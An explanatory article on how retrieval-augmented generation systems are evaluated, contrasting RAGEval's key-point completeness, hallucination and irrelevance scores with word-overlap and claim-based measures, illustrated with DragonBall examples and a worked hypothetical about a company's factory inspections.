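# Completeness, hallucination and irrelevance as separate scores for retrieval-augmented generation over many documents

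## What does a retrieval-augmented system do, and what does a single accuracy score hide?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them, along with the question, to a language model, which writes the answer. A language model on its own has only what it learned in training, so it has no access to a firm's internal files or to anything published after its training ended. RAG supplies that material when someone asks a question, and it lets a reader check the answer against the documents. Several legal research services work this way, as do the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results.

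RAG answers can still leave out facts that the question required, state things that are false or that no document supports, or include material the question didn't ask for. *RAGEval* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) proposed separate scores for completeness, hallucination and irrelevance, all computed from a list of facts that a correct answer should contain. Other researchers base their scores on the claims in the answer.

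### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software extracts plain text from the documents and splits it into passages, often called chunks, because a language model can read only a limited amount at once. An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A database called the index stores these vectors. When a question comes in, the same embedding model converts it into a vector, and the system ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the question's. The k highest-ranked passages, the "top k", go into the prompt with the question, and the language model writes its answer from that prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Gao, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes this sequence as the earliest and simplest form of the method. Many later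 systems add a reranking step, in which a second model reorders the retrieved passages before the system chooses which ones to put in the prompt.

In their main experiments, Zhu and colleagues used passages of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and set k to 5, so the model received at most about 2,560 tokens of the collection for each question. They limited its answers to 256 tokens.

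A fact can drop out at any of these steps. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) traces wrong answers back to the step that caused them, mainly using DragonBall, a test set that Zhu and colleagues built from computer-generated financial, legal and medical documents. One question asked what platform a travel company had introduced in April 2019. The splitting step had cut away the sentence that called it an online booking platform, so the passage that reached the model mentioned only a "user-friendly platform", and the system replied that the documents did not specify which one. Another question asked about the financing of two companies, but every top-ranked passage was about the same company, so the model had no evidence on the other.

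Missing evidence can also cause the system to make a false statement. When asked which of two defendants had the longer prison sentence, the system named G. Torres, with four years, although H. Price had received eight. The search had found the passage with Price's sentence, but the reranking step placed it too low to reach the model.

The language model can also fail even when it is given the right passages. In one answer, it added two figures from the documents and reported that a company had cut its liabilities by $50 million, when the correct figure was $30 million. When asked in another case for the facts of a defendant's crime, it gave the verdict and the sentence, which were accurate but irrelevant.

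Leung and colleagues used an automatic classifier to attribute 832 wrong answers on the English part of DragonBall to the steps that caused them: 239 to splitting, 262 to retrieval, 59 to reranking and 272 to generation. By this count, about two-thirds of the errors began before generation. The division is rough, since the classifier agreed with human annotators about the responsible step only 57.8% of the time and attributed errors to generation more often than they did. Outright fabrication accounted for only 34 errors, but misinterpretation of the retrieved passages accounted for another 178, and a broad definition of hallucination would include both.

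A reader cannot tell what caused an omission. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) therefore sorts the statements that a medical answer must contain into three groups: those for which the system retrieved the evidence and cited it, retrieved it but did not cite it, or never retrieved it. A better search would help only with the last group. Retrieval recall, the usual measure of search, is the share of the needed evidence that the search finds. Even perfect recall guarantees little if the collection lacks the answer. This is the first failure listed in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024), which draws on three RAG projects. In that case the system should say that it doesn't know, but the model can still answer if the question is close to the collection's subject.

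### Three meanings of "many documents"

Saying that a RAG system handles many documents can mean three things. The first is that the collection is large. Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, searches a publisher's whole store of cases, codes and regulations, where it is difficult to find the few relevant passages among many similar ones. The second is that the prompt holds many passages. The medical study passed 16 to the model, while Zhu and colleagues passed 5. A longer prompt gives the model more evidence but also more text to ignore. The third is that the facts needed for the answer are scattered over many documents, as in the question about two companies' financing.

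These quantities vary independently. One sentence may be enough to answer a question that requires searching the whole web, while a question about a folder of three short reports may need all three. The quantities also constrain one another. If five required facts are in five separate passages and k is 4, the model receives evidence for at most four of them, however good the ranking is.

### Truth and grounding

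Leung and colleagues' classification leaves out faults in the documents themselves, which can lead a RAG system to give a false answer even when it works correctly. A claim is grounded when the supplied documents support it, and true when it matches the world. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, developed an early procedure for human annotators to judge whether identified sources support a model's statements, but not whether those statements are true. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that a correct claim may have no support in the sources, and that a well-supported claim may be false because the source is wrong.

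*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times article in the Miami Herald, describes a Google summary that was false even though it matched its source. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota that never took place, and listed himself as the winner. A day later he searched Google for the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists, and Google's summary ranked him first and cited his win. The article also describes a summary that contradicted a correct source. It linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma among its inductees, but said there was no record of his induction.

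A wrong source is often harder to spot than a hoax. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial legal research tools and describe an answer from Lexis+ AI about abortion law. The answer cited a real case that was still good law, but it relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Computer scientists would usually call this answer grounded, because it follows the document supplied. Magesh and colleagues use the word only for answers that rest on the law in force, so they count this one as a hallucination.

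The figures behind the Times article show how far the two qualities diverge in practice. Oumi, a company that builds claim-checking models, put the questions of SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, to Google search. About 91% of the summaries that it could assess in early 2026 contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. An earlier round in October 2025, with an older Google model, had found 85% correct. Among correct answers, the share lacking full support rose from 37% to 56% between the two rounds. These figures imply that the share of all answers both correct and fully supported fell from roughly 54% to 39%, even though accuracy rose. Oumi had to assume that Google's model saw only the cited text fragments with their page titles and addresses, so some claims it marked as unsupported may have rested on text it could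 not see. Full support was also a harder test than correctness, because it required every claim in the summary to be supported, not just the fact asked for.

DragonBall cannot reveal this kind of divergence because its companies, patients and court cases come from generated documents, so there are no real facts for those documents to misreport. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Gan, Yu and colleagues (2025) distinguish between comparing an answer with the question (relevance), with the retrieved documents (faithfulness) and with a reference answer, which the evaluator treats as correct (correctness). If the reference answer comes from a faulty document, an answer that repeats the fault will score as correct.

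### A worked example

Suppose a kitchen appliance maker called Ostrell has factories at Ashby, Brill and Corley. An employee asks the company's RAG system, "Which of our factories did safety inspectors visit in 2025, what did they find, and what happened as a result?" The reference answer contains five key points, each a single fact that a complete answer should include. The evidence for each point is in a different document.

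| | Key point | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Inspectors visited all three factories in 2025. | Annual report |
| K2 | Ashby passed with no violations. | Ashby inspection report |
| K3 | Inspectors found blocked fire exits at Brill. | Brill inspection report |
| K4 | The regulator fined Ostrell £40,000 over the exits at Brill. | Penalty notice |
| K5 | Inspectors shut down the paint line at Corley because of faulty ventilation. | Corley inspection report |

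With k set to 4, the search returns one passage from each document except the Corley report. Retrieval recall is therefore four out of five. The system writes:

"Inspectors visited all three Ostrell factories in 2025. Ashby passed with no violations. At Brill, inspectors found blocked fire exits, and the regulator fined the company £400,000 over them. Brill has since appointed a new safety manager, and inspectors will return there in March. Ostrell, founded in 1962, sells its appliances in 14 countries."

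This answer makes eight claims, a claim being one factual statement in the system's own text.

| | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Inspectors visited all three factories in 2025. | States K1 correctly |
| C2 | Ashby passed with no violations. | States K2 correctly |
| C3 | Inspectors found blocked fire exits at Brill. | States K3 correctly |
| C4 | The regulator fined Ostrell £400,000 over the exits at Brill. | Contradicts K4 |
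| C5 | Brill has appointed a new safety manager. | Unsupported; touches no key point |
| C6 | Inspectors will return to Brill in March. | Unsupported; touches no key point |
| C7 | Ostrell dates from 1962. | True and in the annual report, but off-topic |
| C8 | Ostrell sells its appliances in 14 countries. | True and in the annual report, but off-topic |

The answer omits K5. C5 and C6 would be useful if they were true, but no document in the collection confirms or refutes either. C7 and C8 are well supported but don't answer the question. C4 misstates the fine in the penalty notice, so it is both false and ungrounded. If the notice had misprinted the fine as £400,000, C4 would have been grounded but still false.

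### What one grade hides

Suppose a strict grader marks an answer right only if it states every key point and contains nothing false. The original answer scores zero. So does a refusal such as "I could not find this information", and so does a wholly invented reply, in which inspectors visited only Ashby and found asbestos there, Brill had clear exits and no fine, and Corley's paint line ran all year without interruption. These three replies would affect the employee very differently. After the refusal, she would open the inspection reports herself. The original answer gives her three correct facts, but it also gives a fine ten times too large and omits the shutdown at Corley. The invented reply would mislead her on every point she asked about.

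Strict grading also doesn't reward caution. If the system had left out the size of the fine because it was uncertain, its answer would have been more reliable but would still have scored zero. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) criticize most of the popular tests of language models for marking abstentions as errors and giving no credit for omitting a dubious detail. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that o4-mini answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, so accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 26%, because gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of them.

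Adding a third label for refusals partly solves this problem. Magesh and colleagues sort answers into accurate, hallucinated and incomplete, and the tools they tested in 2024 failed in different ways. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on about a third of the questions, while Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI failed to give a complete answer to more than 60%. But under their rules, any factual error makes the whole response a hallucination, so the Ostrell answer would get the same label as the invented one. They also count a partly complete answer as correct. If the fine and the two unsupported claims were deleted and proper citations added, the Ostrell answer would count as accurate even though it omits Corley.

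Finer grades can still give answers with different faults the same score. *RAGtifier* (2025) includes a grading prompt that gives 2 for a correct answer with no irrelevant material, 1 for a correct answer with some, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an incorrect answer. The Ostrell answer gets three parts right and one wrong, and includes padding, so it fits none of these descriptions. Partial credit by key point would give it three out of five, or 60%. An answer that stated only K1, K2 and K3 would also get 60%, even though it left out the false fine, the unsupported claims and the company history.

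## How are the three scores computed from key points?

Zhu and colleagues separate those two answers by recording what became of the key points that an answer did not get right. An automatic judge, which is a language model following written instructions, compares the answer with every key point and gives each point one label. The label is Relevant if the answer states the point correctly, Wrong if the answer contradicts it, and Irrelevant if the answer does neither. For an answer A and a list K of n key points, the scores are:

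- Completeness: Comp(A, K) = (number of key points labeled Relevant) / n
- Key-point hallucination: Hallu(A, K) = (number of key points labeled Wrong) / n
- Key-point irrelevance: Irr(A, K) = 1 − Comp(A, K) − Hallu(A, K)

Zhu and colleagues call the last two simply "hallucination" and "irrelevance".

In the Ostrell answer, K1, K2 and K3 are Relevant. K4 is Wrong because the answer gives ten times the correct fine, and K5 is Irrelevant because the answer never mentions Corley. The answer scores 60% for completeness, 20% for hallucination and 20% for irrelevance. The shorter answer that states only K1, K2 and K3 scores 60%, 0% and 40%.

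### From sample documents to key points

Real documents in finance, law and medicine are often confidential, and expert annotators are expensive. Zhu and colleagues therefore choose the facts first and have a language model write documents based on them, so they know in advance what each document should contain.

A language model first reads a few real examples of one type of document, such as court judgments. It then writes a schema, a blank form listing the kinds of fact that such documents contain. The schema for criminal judgments has fields for the court, the judge, the defendant's name and occupation, the dates of detention and arrest, each crime with its evidence, and the sentence.

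A configuration is a filled-in copy of the form. Ordinary programs fill in dates and other structured values, and a language model writes the parts that need free description. In one configuration, the defendant is J. Gonzalez, a senior inspector in the Clarksville tax department, who receives five years in prison for "bending the law for personal gain". The judgment is dated May 15, 2023.

A language model then turns the configuration into a full document. GPT-4o writes a company's annual report in three parts (finances, corporate governance, and environmental and social responsibility), using a summary of the company for each part so that they fit together. In legal documents, the model cites articles of law only by number, and the correct citations are added afterwards, which keeps it from inventing the text of a statute.

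GPT-4o writes the questions and draft answers from the configuration. It then extracts the references, which are the sentences in the finished document that support each answer. If the references contain something that the draft answer lacks, the model adds it to the answer. If the answer contains something that no reference supports, the model searches the document again and deletes the unsupported part if it still finds no support. The revised answer becomes the reference answer.

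Finally, GPT-4o condenses the reference answer into key points, usually three to five. They cover the necessary facts, any inferences the question calls for, and the final conclusion. Every point carries the same weight, so how finely the model divides an answer affects the scores.

Questions about the Gonzalez judgment range from one that requires only its date to one that requires a summary of the crimes. The reference answer for the summary describes how Gonzalez cut a construction company's tax liability for $50,000, reduced a boutique's late-filing penalties for $30,000, and passed confidential details of tax investigations to a drug company for $45,000.

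A third question is how many times Gonzalez bent the law, and the reference answer is four. The supporting sentences describe only three specific bribes, along with a general statement that she manipulated audits and reports and reduced penalties for several businesses. The reference answer counts the manipulation of audits as a separate instance. Answering "three" would be reasonable, but the judge would still have to mark it Wrong.

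Such cases seem to be uncommon. Zhu and colleagues had annotators grade 420 sets of questions, references and answers on a scale from 0 to 5, and about 95% or more received a 4 or a 5. A 5 meant completely correct and fluent, and a 4 meant correct but with redundant information. The annotators checked whether the answers were right, but not whether a list of key points contains everything a user would want.

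### The DragonBall dataset

Zhu and colleagues used this process to build DragonBall, which has 6,711 questions about 216 documents: 80 in finance, 60 in law and 76 in medicine. Half of the documents are in Chinese and half in English. Leung and colleagues worked with 3,108 English questions and 3,601 Chinese ones, two fewer in total than the published count.

The questions fall into seven types:

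| Question type | Share of questions | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Information integration | 22.21% | Combining separate facts from two documents |
| Factual | 19.35% | Finding one specific detail |
| Summarization | 17.28% | Covering all the relevant information in a document |
| Multi-hop reasoning | 16.10% | Linking several facts within a document |
| Numerical comparison | 10.40% | Finding figures and comparing them |
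| Unanswerable | 7.51% | Recognizing that the documents do not contain the answer |
| Temporal sequence | 7.15% | Putting events from different documents in order |

About 40% of the dataset consists of information integration, numerical comparison and temporal sequence questions, the types that draw on more than one document. DragonBall therefore tests whether a system can assemble scattered facts, though usually from only a few documents at a time. It is a much weaker test of searching a very large collection, because it contains only 216 documents.

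The first version of the paper, from August 2024, also lists 14.54% of questions as having more than four "reference documents". These are probably supporting passages, because only 20.82% of questions in the same list have a single reference document, yet more than half of the dataset consists of question types that use one document.

Many of the unanswerable questions arise because GPT-4o writes questions from the configuration, and some facts in the configuration never made it into the finished document. A question about such a fact has no answer in the collection, so its reference answer becomes "Unable to answer". Where this produced too few unanswerable questions, Zhu and colleagues wrote more.

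When a question can't be answered from the documents, the only key point is that they do not contain the answer, so a system scores 100% for completeness by declining to answer. On an answerable question, declining scores zero for completeness and 100% for irrelevance. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, the question is on which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium is listed. The documents don't contain this information, but the system answered "The New York Stock Exchange" because some irrelevant passages mentioned New York. That answer contradicts the only key point, so it would score 100% for hallucination.

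An average over all questions therefore mixes two abilities. Zhu and colleagues report results by question type for a system that received five passages of 512 tokens each. On English financial documents, completeness was 86.00% for factual questions, 60.12% for summaries and 54.00% for unanswerable questions. For unanswerable questions, it ranged from 22.00% on Chinese financial documents to 98.00% on English medical ones. The averages in this breakdown weight the seven question types equally, so unanswerable questions count for a seventh of the total, nearly twice their share of DragonBall. This weighting would benefit a system that is quick to refuse.

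The references can also be used to score the search step. For retrieval recall, RAGEval counts a reference as found only if every sentence in it appears in the retrieved passages. A second measure, the effective information rate, is the share of words in the retrieved passages that belong to the references found. It falls as the system passes more unneeded text to the model. Neither measure requires a judge, because a program can match the sentences. For the Ostrell question, recall of four out of five would suggest that the Corley shutdown is missing because of the search, which the irrelevance score alone could not show.

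### How the judge decides

A key point gets the label Relevant only if the answer presents it accurately and without contradiction. An answer that gave the Brill fine as £40,000 in one sentence and £400,000 in another should therefore not get credit for K4. This means a system can't raise its completeness by giving several incompatible figures.

The standard for numbers is strict. In an example in the judge's prompt, the key point gives a fall of 21.6%, the answer gives 20.7%, and the correct label is Wrong. The labels have no degrees, so this small error counts as much as the tenfold error in the Ostrell fine. That might be reasonable for an auditor, but someone who wants to know whether sales fell by about a fifth would probably prefer the slightly wrong figure to none, even though the scores penalize an omission less.

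The judge compares the answer with the key points, and the formulas do not use the retrieved passages. Completeness therefore measures agreement with the reference answer. If a model had never received the penalty notice but guessed the £40,000 fine correctly, K4 would still be Relevant.

DragonBall's companies and defendants are invented, so lucky recall of this kind is unlikely. Zhu and colleagues give this as one advantage of their approach, because with older test sets it is often unclear whether a correct answer came from the documents or from the model's training. Leung and colleagues provide some indirect support, since their classifier attributed only 4 of 832 wrong English answers mainly to the model's reliance on prior knowledge. But they counted only errors, so the figure doesn't show how often prior knowledge helped a model answer correctly.

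### What follows from one label per key point

RAGEval gives every key point exactly one label, so the three scores for an answer always add up to 100%. Any two of them therefore determine the third.

The published averages follow this rule approximately. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4o's three scores on Chinese questions add up to 99.56%. Calculating irrelevance by subtraction, as the paper's formula prescribes, would have made the total exactly 100%. The published irrelevance score presumably comes from counting the Irrelevant labels directly, and the judge may have failed to return a usable label for a few key points.

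The scores are also coarse when a question has few key points. With n key points, an answer can receive (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 combinations of the three scores. That is 21 combinations for the five Ostrell points, but only three for a single key point, because one score must be 100% and the other two zero.

The fixed total also limits what a comparison between systems can show. Write C, H and I for completeness, hallucination and irrelevance. Because C + H + I never changes, the covariances across any group of systems must satisfy

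Cov(C, H) + Cov(C, I) = −Var(C).

If completeness varies at all, the right-hand side is negative, so completeness must be negatively correlated with at least one of the other two scores. When systems with high completeness also have low hallucination, that pattern partly results from how the scores are calculated, so the two scores shouldn't count as separate findings in a system's favor.

For the same reason, hallucination can fall whether or not completeness rises. Suppose the company's engineers remove the false fine from the Ostrell answer. If the new version gives the correct fine, the scores move from 60/20/20 to 80/0/20. If it omits the fine, they move to 60/0/40. Hallucination drops from 20% to zero in both cases, so only completeness or irrelevance shows whether the employee learned anything more.

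Here are the scores for the replies discussed so far, along with a trimmed version of the original answer:

| Reply to the Ostrell question | Completeness | Key-point hallucination | Key-point irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Refusal | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wholly invented reply | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Only K1, K2 and K3 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Original answer without C5 to C8 | 60% | 20% | 20% |

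The first three replies, which the strict grader all marked zero, have very different scores here. The original answer also scores differently from the one that stated only three correct points. But the last row is identical to the first. Deleting the invented safety manager, the invented return visit and the company history doesn't change the scores, and adding ten more inventions of the same sort wouldn't either, because none of these claims addresses a key point.

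Two of Leung and colleagues' examples show the same limitation in real output. In each, the question was what sentences two defendants received. The first answer correctly gave M. Cooper's sentence as four years but left out Y. Nelson's three-year sentence. The second correctly gave M. Ward's sentence as four years, but replaced Q. Ruiz's five-year sentence with a claim that Ruiz had 30 days to appeal, which came from mixing up facts about the two defendants. If each defendant's sentence is one key point, both answers score 50% for completeness, 0% for hallucination and 50% for irrelevance, so the scores don't penalize the second answer for the mix-up.

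An invented claim does count toward the hallucination score when it contradicts a key point. In another of Leung and colleagues' examples, the system was asked about the medical history of a patient called K. Mendoza and described a history of Parkinson's disease. The reference answer was that Mendoza had been generally healthy before the symptoms began, so a judge should mark that point Wrong. The hallucination score therefore depends on the question. If the question had been about Mendoza's treatment, the same invention could have left the score unchanged.

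In RAGEval, irrelevance is the percentage of key points that the answer fails to address, so it measures omission. The name is the most misleading of the three, because an "irrelevant" answer ordinarily means one containing material unrelated to the question. A one-line refusal has an irrelevance of 100%, although it contains no such material. An answer that states all five Ostrell points and then adds three pages of company history has an irrelevance of zero.

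### The nine-model comparison

Zhu and colleagues used the scores to compare nine language models in common use in 2024. Two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. The other seven were much smaller models with open weights: MiniCPM-2B, Phi3-mini, Baichuan-2-7B, Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen1.5-14B and Qwen2-7B. All nine have since been superseded, so the comparison is now mainly useful for understanding the scores.

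Every model received the same prompt. In the first version of the paper, the test used the first 50 questions of each type, or 350 for each field in each language.

On the English questions in the published version, GPT-4o stated 69.36% of the key points correctly, contradicted 13.79% and left out 16.85%. Llama3-8B had the second-lowest hallucination score of the nine models but ranked sixth on completeness. At least four of the five models with higher completeness also contradicted more key points than Llama3-8B, and because the three scores add up to 100%, those models must have left out fewer. Someone choosing a model by hallucination alone would have put Llama3-8B near the top without seeing how much it omitted.

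Two models had even closer completeness scores in the first version of the paper, where GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 65.40% on English questions and Llama3-8B scored 65.24%. Completeness counts only correct key points, so it doesn't show that GPT-3.5-Turbo contradicted more key points than Llama3-8B (19.01% against 15.82%) and omitted fewer (15.56% against 18.94%).

On the Chinese questions in that version, GPT-4o had the highest completeness (51.87%) and the lowest hallucination (27.97%), but also the highest irrelevance of the eight models in the table (19.72%). GPT-3.5-Turbo contradicted 36.01% of the key points and omitted 16.26%. Part of GPT-4o's lower hallucination score thus came from omitting facts that GPT-3.5-Turbo got wrong.

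The results changed between the two versions. GPT-4o's completeness on Chinese questions rose from 51.87% to 79.13%, and Baichuan-2-7B's from 40.09% to 60.25%. In English, GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 68.45% to 69.36%, but Llama3-8B fell from third place on completeness among eight models to sixth among nine. Because of shifts this large, a RAGEval score is meaningful only relative to other scores from the same test. A completeness of 60% could be near the bottom of one table but higher than every score in another.

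Small differences within a table may also be due to chance. Completeness for a single question lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. With around a thousand questions per language, the standard error of a model's average can be as high as about 1.5 percentage points. GPT-4o's lead of 3.21 points over Llama3-8B in the first version may be real, but the gap of 0.16 points between Llama3-8B and GPT-3.5-Turbo is far too small to rank them.

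### Comparison with word overlap

Before language models became good enough to act as judges, researchers usually scored a generated answer by counting the words it shared with a reference answer. Two such measures, ROUGE-L and BLEU, are still widely used. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the answer has a words and the reference has r, the score is usually 2L/(a + r). BLEU counts how many of the answer's runs of typically one to four words also occur in the reference, and it penalizes answers shorter than the reference.

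ROUGE-L and BLEU can both score a false sentence far above a true one. Suppose the reference is K4, "The regulator fined Ostrell £40,000 over the exits at Brill." The false claim C4 changes one of its ten words, so L is 9 and the ROUGE-L score is 18/20, or 90%. A correct paraphrase is "Brill's blocked exits cost Ostrell a £40,000 penalty from the regulator." It has eleven words, and the longest sequence it shares with the reference is "Ostrell £40,000 the", so it scores 6/21, or 29%. BLEU gives the false sentence about 66% and the true one zero, because the true one shares no run of three words with the reference. A competent judge would mark K4 Wrong for the false sentence and Relevant for the paraphrase.

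In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, completeness and ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, ranked two models in opposite orders. On Chinese questions in the published version, Baichuan-2-7B had the highest ROUGE-L score, 38.30, and a completeness of 60.25%. GPT-4o had a ROUGE-L score of 21.30 and a completeness of 79.13%. A developer going by word overlap would have chosen Baichuan-2-7B, even though the share of required facts it stated was about 19 percentage points lower.

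The disagreement extended beyond those two models. Across the eight models in the first version's table, the rank correlation between completeness and ROUGE-L works out at −0.14 in English and −0.43 in Chinese, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. With only eight models, neither value is reliably different from zero, but if ROUGE-L were a rough substitute for completeness, the correlation should be clearly positive. Both measures did rank GPT-3.5-Turbo second in English.

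*DRAGOn* (2025), which tests RAG systems on a regularly updated collection, reports the same split. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model came first according to a language-model judge, while Google's smaller Gemma 3 12B came first on ROUGE. The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same whichever search method supplied the passages, so the disagreement was not specific to one retrieval set-up.

### Which of the authors' claims the comparison supports

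Zhu and colleagues cite GPT-4o's reputation to argue that the key-point scores reflect ability better than ROUGE-L does. GPT-4o was among the best models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and on OpenCompass, a collection of standard tests. It also did well on the key-point scores but came near the bottom on ROUGE-L.

This is a reasonable first check, but weak evidence. It assumes that the model with the best general reputation is also the best at answering from supplied documents, which is one of the things a RAG test is used to find out. A measure that simply favored well-known models would also pass.

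GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it wrote the questions, the reference answers and the key points, so its answers may favor the same facts as its key points. It does not seem to have won by repeating the wording of the reference answers, since its ROUGE-L scores were not high. Ruling out the first advantage would require key points written by people or by an unrelated model. Zhu and colleagues checked their judge's labels against human annotators. That check is more direct evidence for the scores than GPT-4o's rank, but it used the same key points and so cannot show whether they favored GPT-4o.

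The case against ROUGE-L is stronger than the case for the new scores because it doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. ROUGE-L's formula rewards shared wording, so it can give a false sentence a higher score than a true one, as with the Ostrell fine. The comparison gives good reason not to use word overlap as the main measure of correctness for answers that are several sentences long and can be phrased in many ways.

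Zhu and colleagues also say that the three scores together pinpoint the strengths and weaknesses of RAG models. The contrast between GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama3-8B supports this for contradictions and omissions, but the scores do not show what caused an omission.

Their broadest claim is that the scores help to ensure that answers are "informative, accurate, and relevant". Completeness measures how informative an answer is, at least about the facts on the list. The hallucination score covers accuracy only where the answer addresses a key point. The nine-model comparison does not support the claim about relevance in the ordinary sense, because a model that padded every answer with unrelated material would have received the same three scores as one that did not.

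## What changes when the answer's own claims are counted?

The invented safety manager has no effect on RAGEval's scores because the judge looks only for the facts on the reference list. An evaluator can instead list every claim in the answer and check each one for support. The answer then loses credit for inventing the safety manager, but no longer for omitting the shutdown at Corley.

These two directions correspond to recall and precision, a standard pair of measures in search research:

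- Recall = (number of key points that the answer states correctly) / (number of key points)
- Precision = (number of correct claims in the answer) / (number of claims in the answer)

Completeness is a form of recall. The evaluator writes the key points in advance, so the denominator is the same for every system. For precision and claim hallucination (the share of an answer's claims that its sources do not support), the denominator depends on how much the system writes.

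### The Ostrell answer rescored

Three of the eight claims, C4 to C6, are unsupported, so claim hallucination is 37.5%, nearly double the 20% found by counting key points. C7 and C8, a quarter of the claims, are off-topic. The 20% key-point irrelevance came from the missing shutdown at Corley, not from these two claims.

| Reply to the Ostrell question | Claims | Claim hallucination | Off-topic claims | Key-point hallucination | Completeness |
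|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 8 | 37.5% | 25% | 20% | 60% |
| Original without C5 to C8 | 4 | 25% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Original without C7 and C8 | 6 | 50% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only K1, K2 and K3 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only K2 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Wholly invented reply | 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Refusal | 0 | Undefined | Undefined | 0% | 0% |

Deleting all four extra claims lowers claim hallucination to 25% and leaves the key-point scores unchanged. Deleting only the company history raises claim hallucination to 50%, because three of the remaining six claims are unsupported, even though the answer contains no new errors. A system could also improve its score by padding the answer. Adding seven more true facts from the annual report would lower claim hallucination to three in fifteen, or 20%. An evaluator can guard against this by also reporting the number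 of unsupported claims, which padding doesn't change, or the share of off-topic claims.

Claim scores on their own also favor short answers. A reply that says only that Ashby passed has no unsupported or off-topic claims, but it leaves out four of the five key points. A refusal makes no factual claims, so its claim hallucination is zero divided by zero, and the evaluator needs a separate rule for it.

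Counting claims separates the two answers about prison sentences that had identical key-point scores. The answer that omitted Y. Nelson's sentence made one claim, which was correct. The answer that gave Q. Ruiz 30 days to appeal made one correct claim and one false one, so its claim hallucination is 50%.

### Splitting an answer into claims

All these percentages depend on how the evaluator divides up the text, usually with a language model. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) gives a model the question and the answer and tells it to write one or more statements from each sentence of the answer.

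*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) sets three requirements for extracting claims. Each claim must follow from the original text, the claims together must cover everything checkable in it, and each claim must include enough context to be checked by itself. For example, "Inspectors will return there in March" can't be checked by itself until "there" is replaced with "to Brill".

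Missing context can be harder to notice. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence describes John Smith's support for government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extracted claim is just "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find that he opposes regulation of AI or health care and mark the claim false, even though the original sentence was true. They therefore test whether adding the missing context would change the verdict.

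The claim-extraction method Claimify discards a sentence if its meaning is still ambiguous in context, even when part of the sentence is clear. This keeps the evaluator from checking a misreading, but it also leaves any false statements in those sentences out of the score.

Many evaluators want each claim to be atomic, meaning too small to split further. Metropolitansky and Larson don't require this because it is unclear where the splitting ends. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but those claims can be split again, eventually into claims like "California exists".

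*DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the score depends on how finely the answer is split into claims. C1 is the claim that inspectors visited all three Ostrell factories. If the evaluator splits it into one claim per factory, the answer makes ten claims and claim hallucination falls from 37.5% to 30%. Splitting C4 into a true claim that the regulator fined Ostrell and a false one about the amount lowers it further, to three in eleven, or 27%. *TriQua* (2026) proposes giving partial credit to claims with only one wrong detail, such as the amount in C4.

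Reported error rates for extraction differ widely. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misrepresented its answer, and 13 needed surrounding context to make sense. *MedScore* (2025) reports that when an older method, FActScore, extracted claims from three medical chatbot replies, 81.3% of them were invalid. Both samples are small, but the gap suggests that evaluators should check extraction on the kind of text they plan to score.

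### Scoring without a reference answer

Writing reference answers takes time, and a company that has just built a RAG system may have none. Es and colleagues designed Ragas, an open-source evaluation library, for this situation. Its three original measures use only the question, the retrieved passages and the answer:

- Faithfulness = (number of claims that the retrieved passages support) / (number of claims in the answer)
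- Answer relevance = the average similarity between the user's question and questions that a model generates from the answer
- Context relevance = (number of retrieved sentences needed to answer the question) / (number of retrieved sentences)

Suppose the passage retrieved from Ostrell's annual report mentions the company's founding date and its 14 markets. The retrieved passages then support C1, C2, C3, C7 and C8, so faithfulness is five out of eight, or 62.5%, and claim hallucination is the remaining 37.5%. If those two facts were in a part of the report that the search had not returned, C7 and C8 would count as unsupported and faithfulness would fall to 37.5%.

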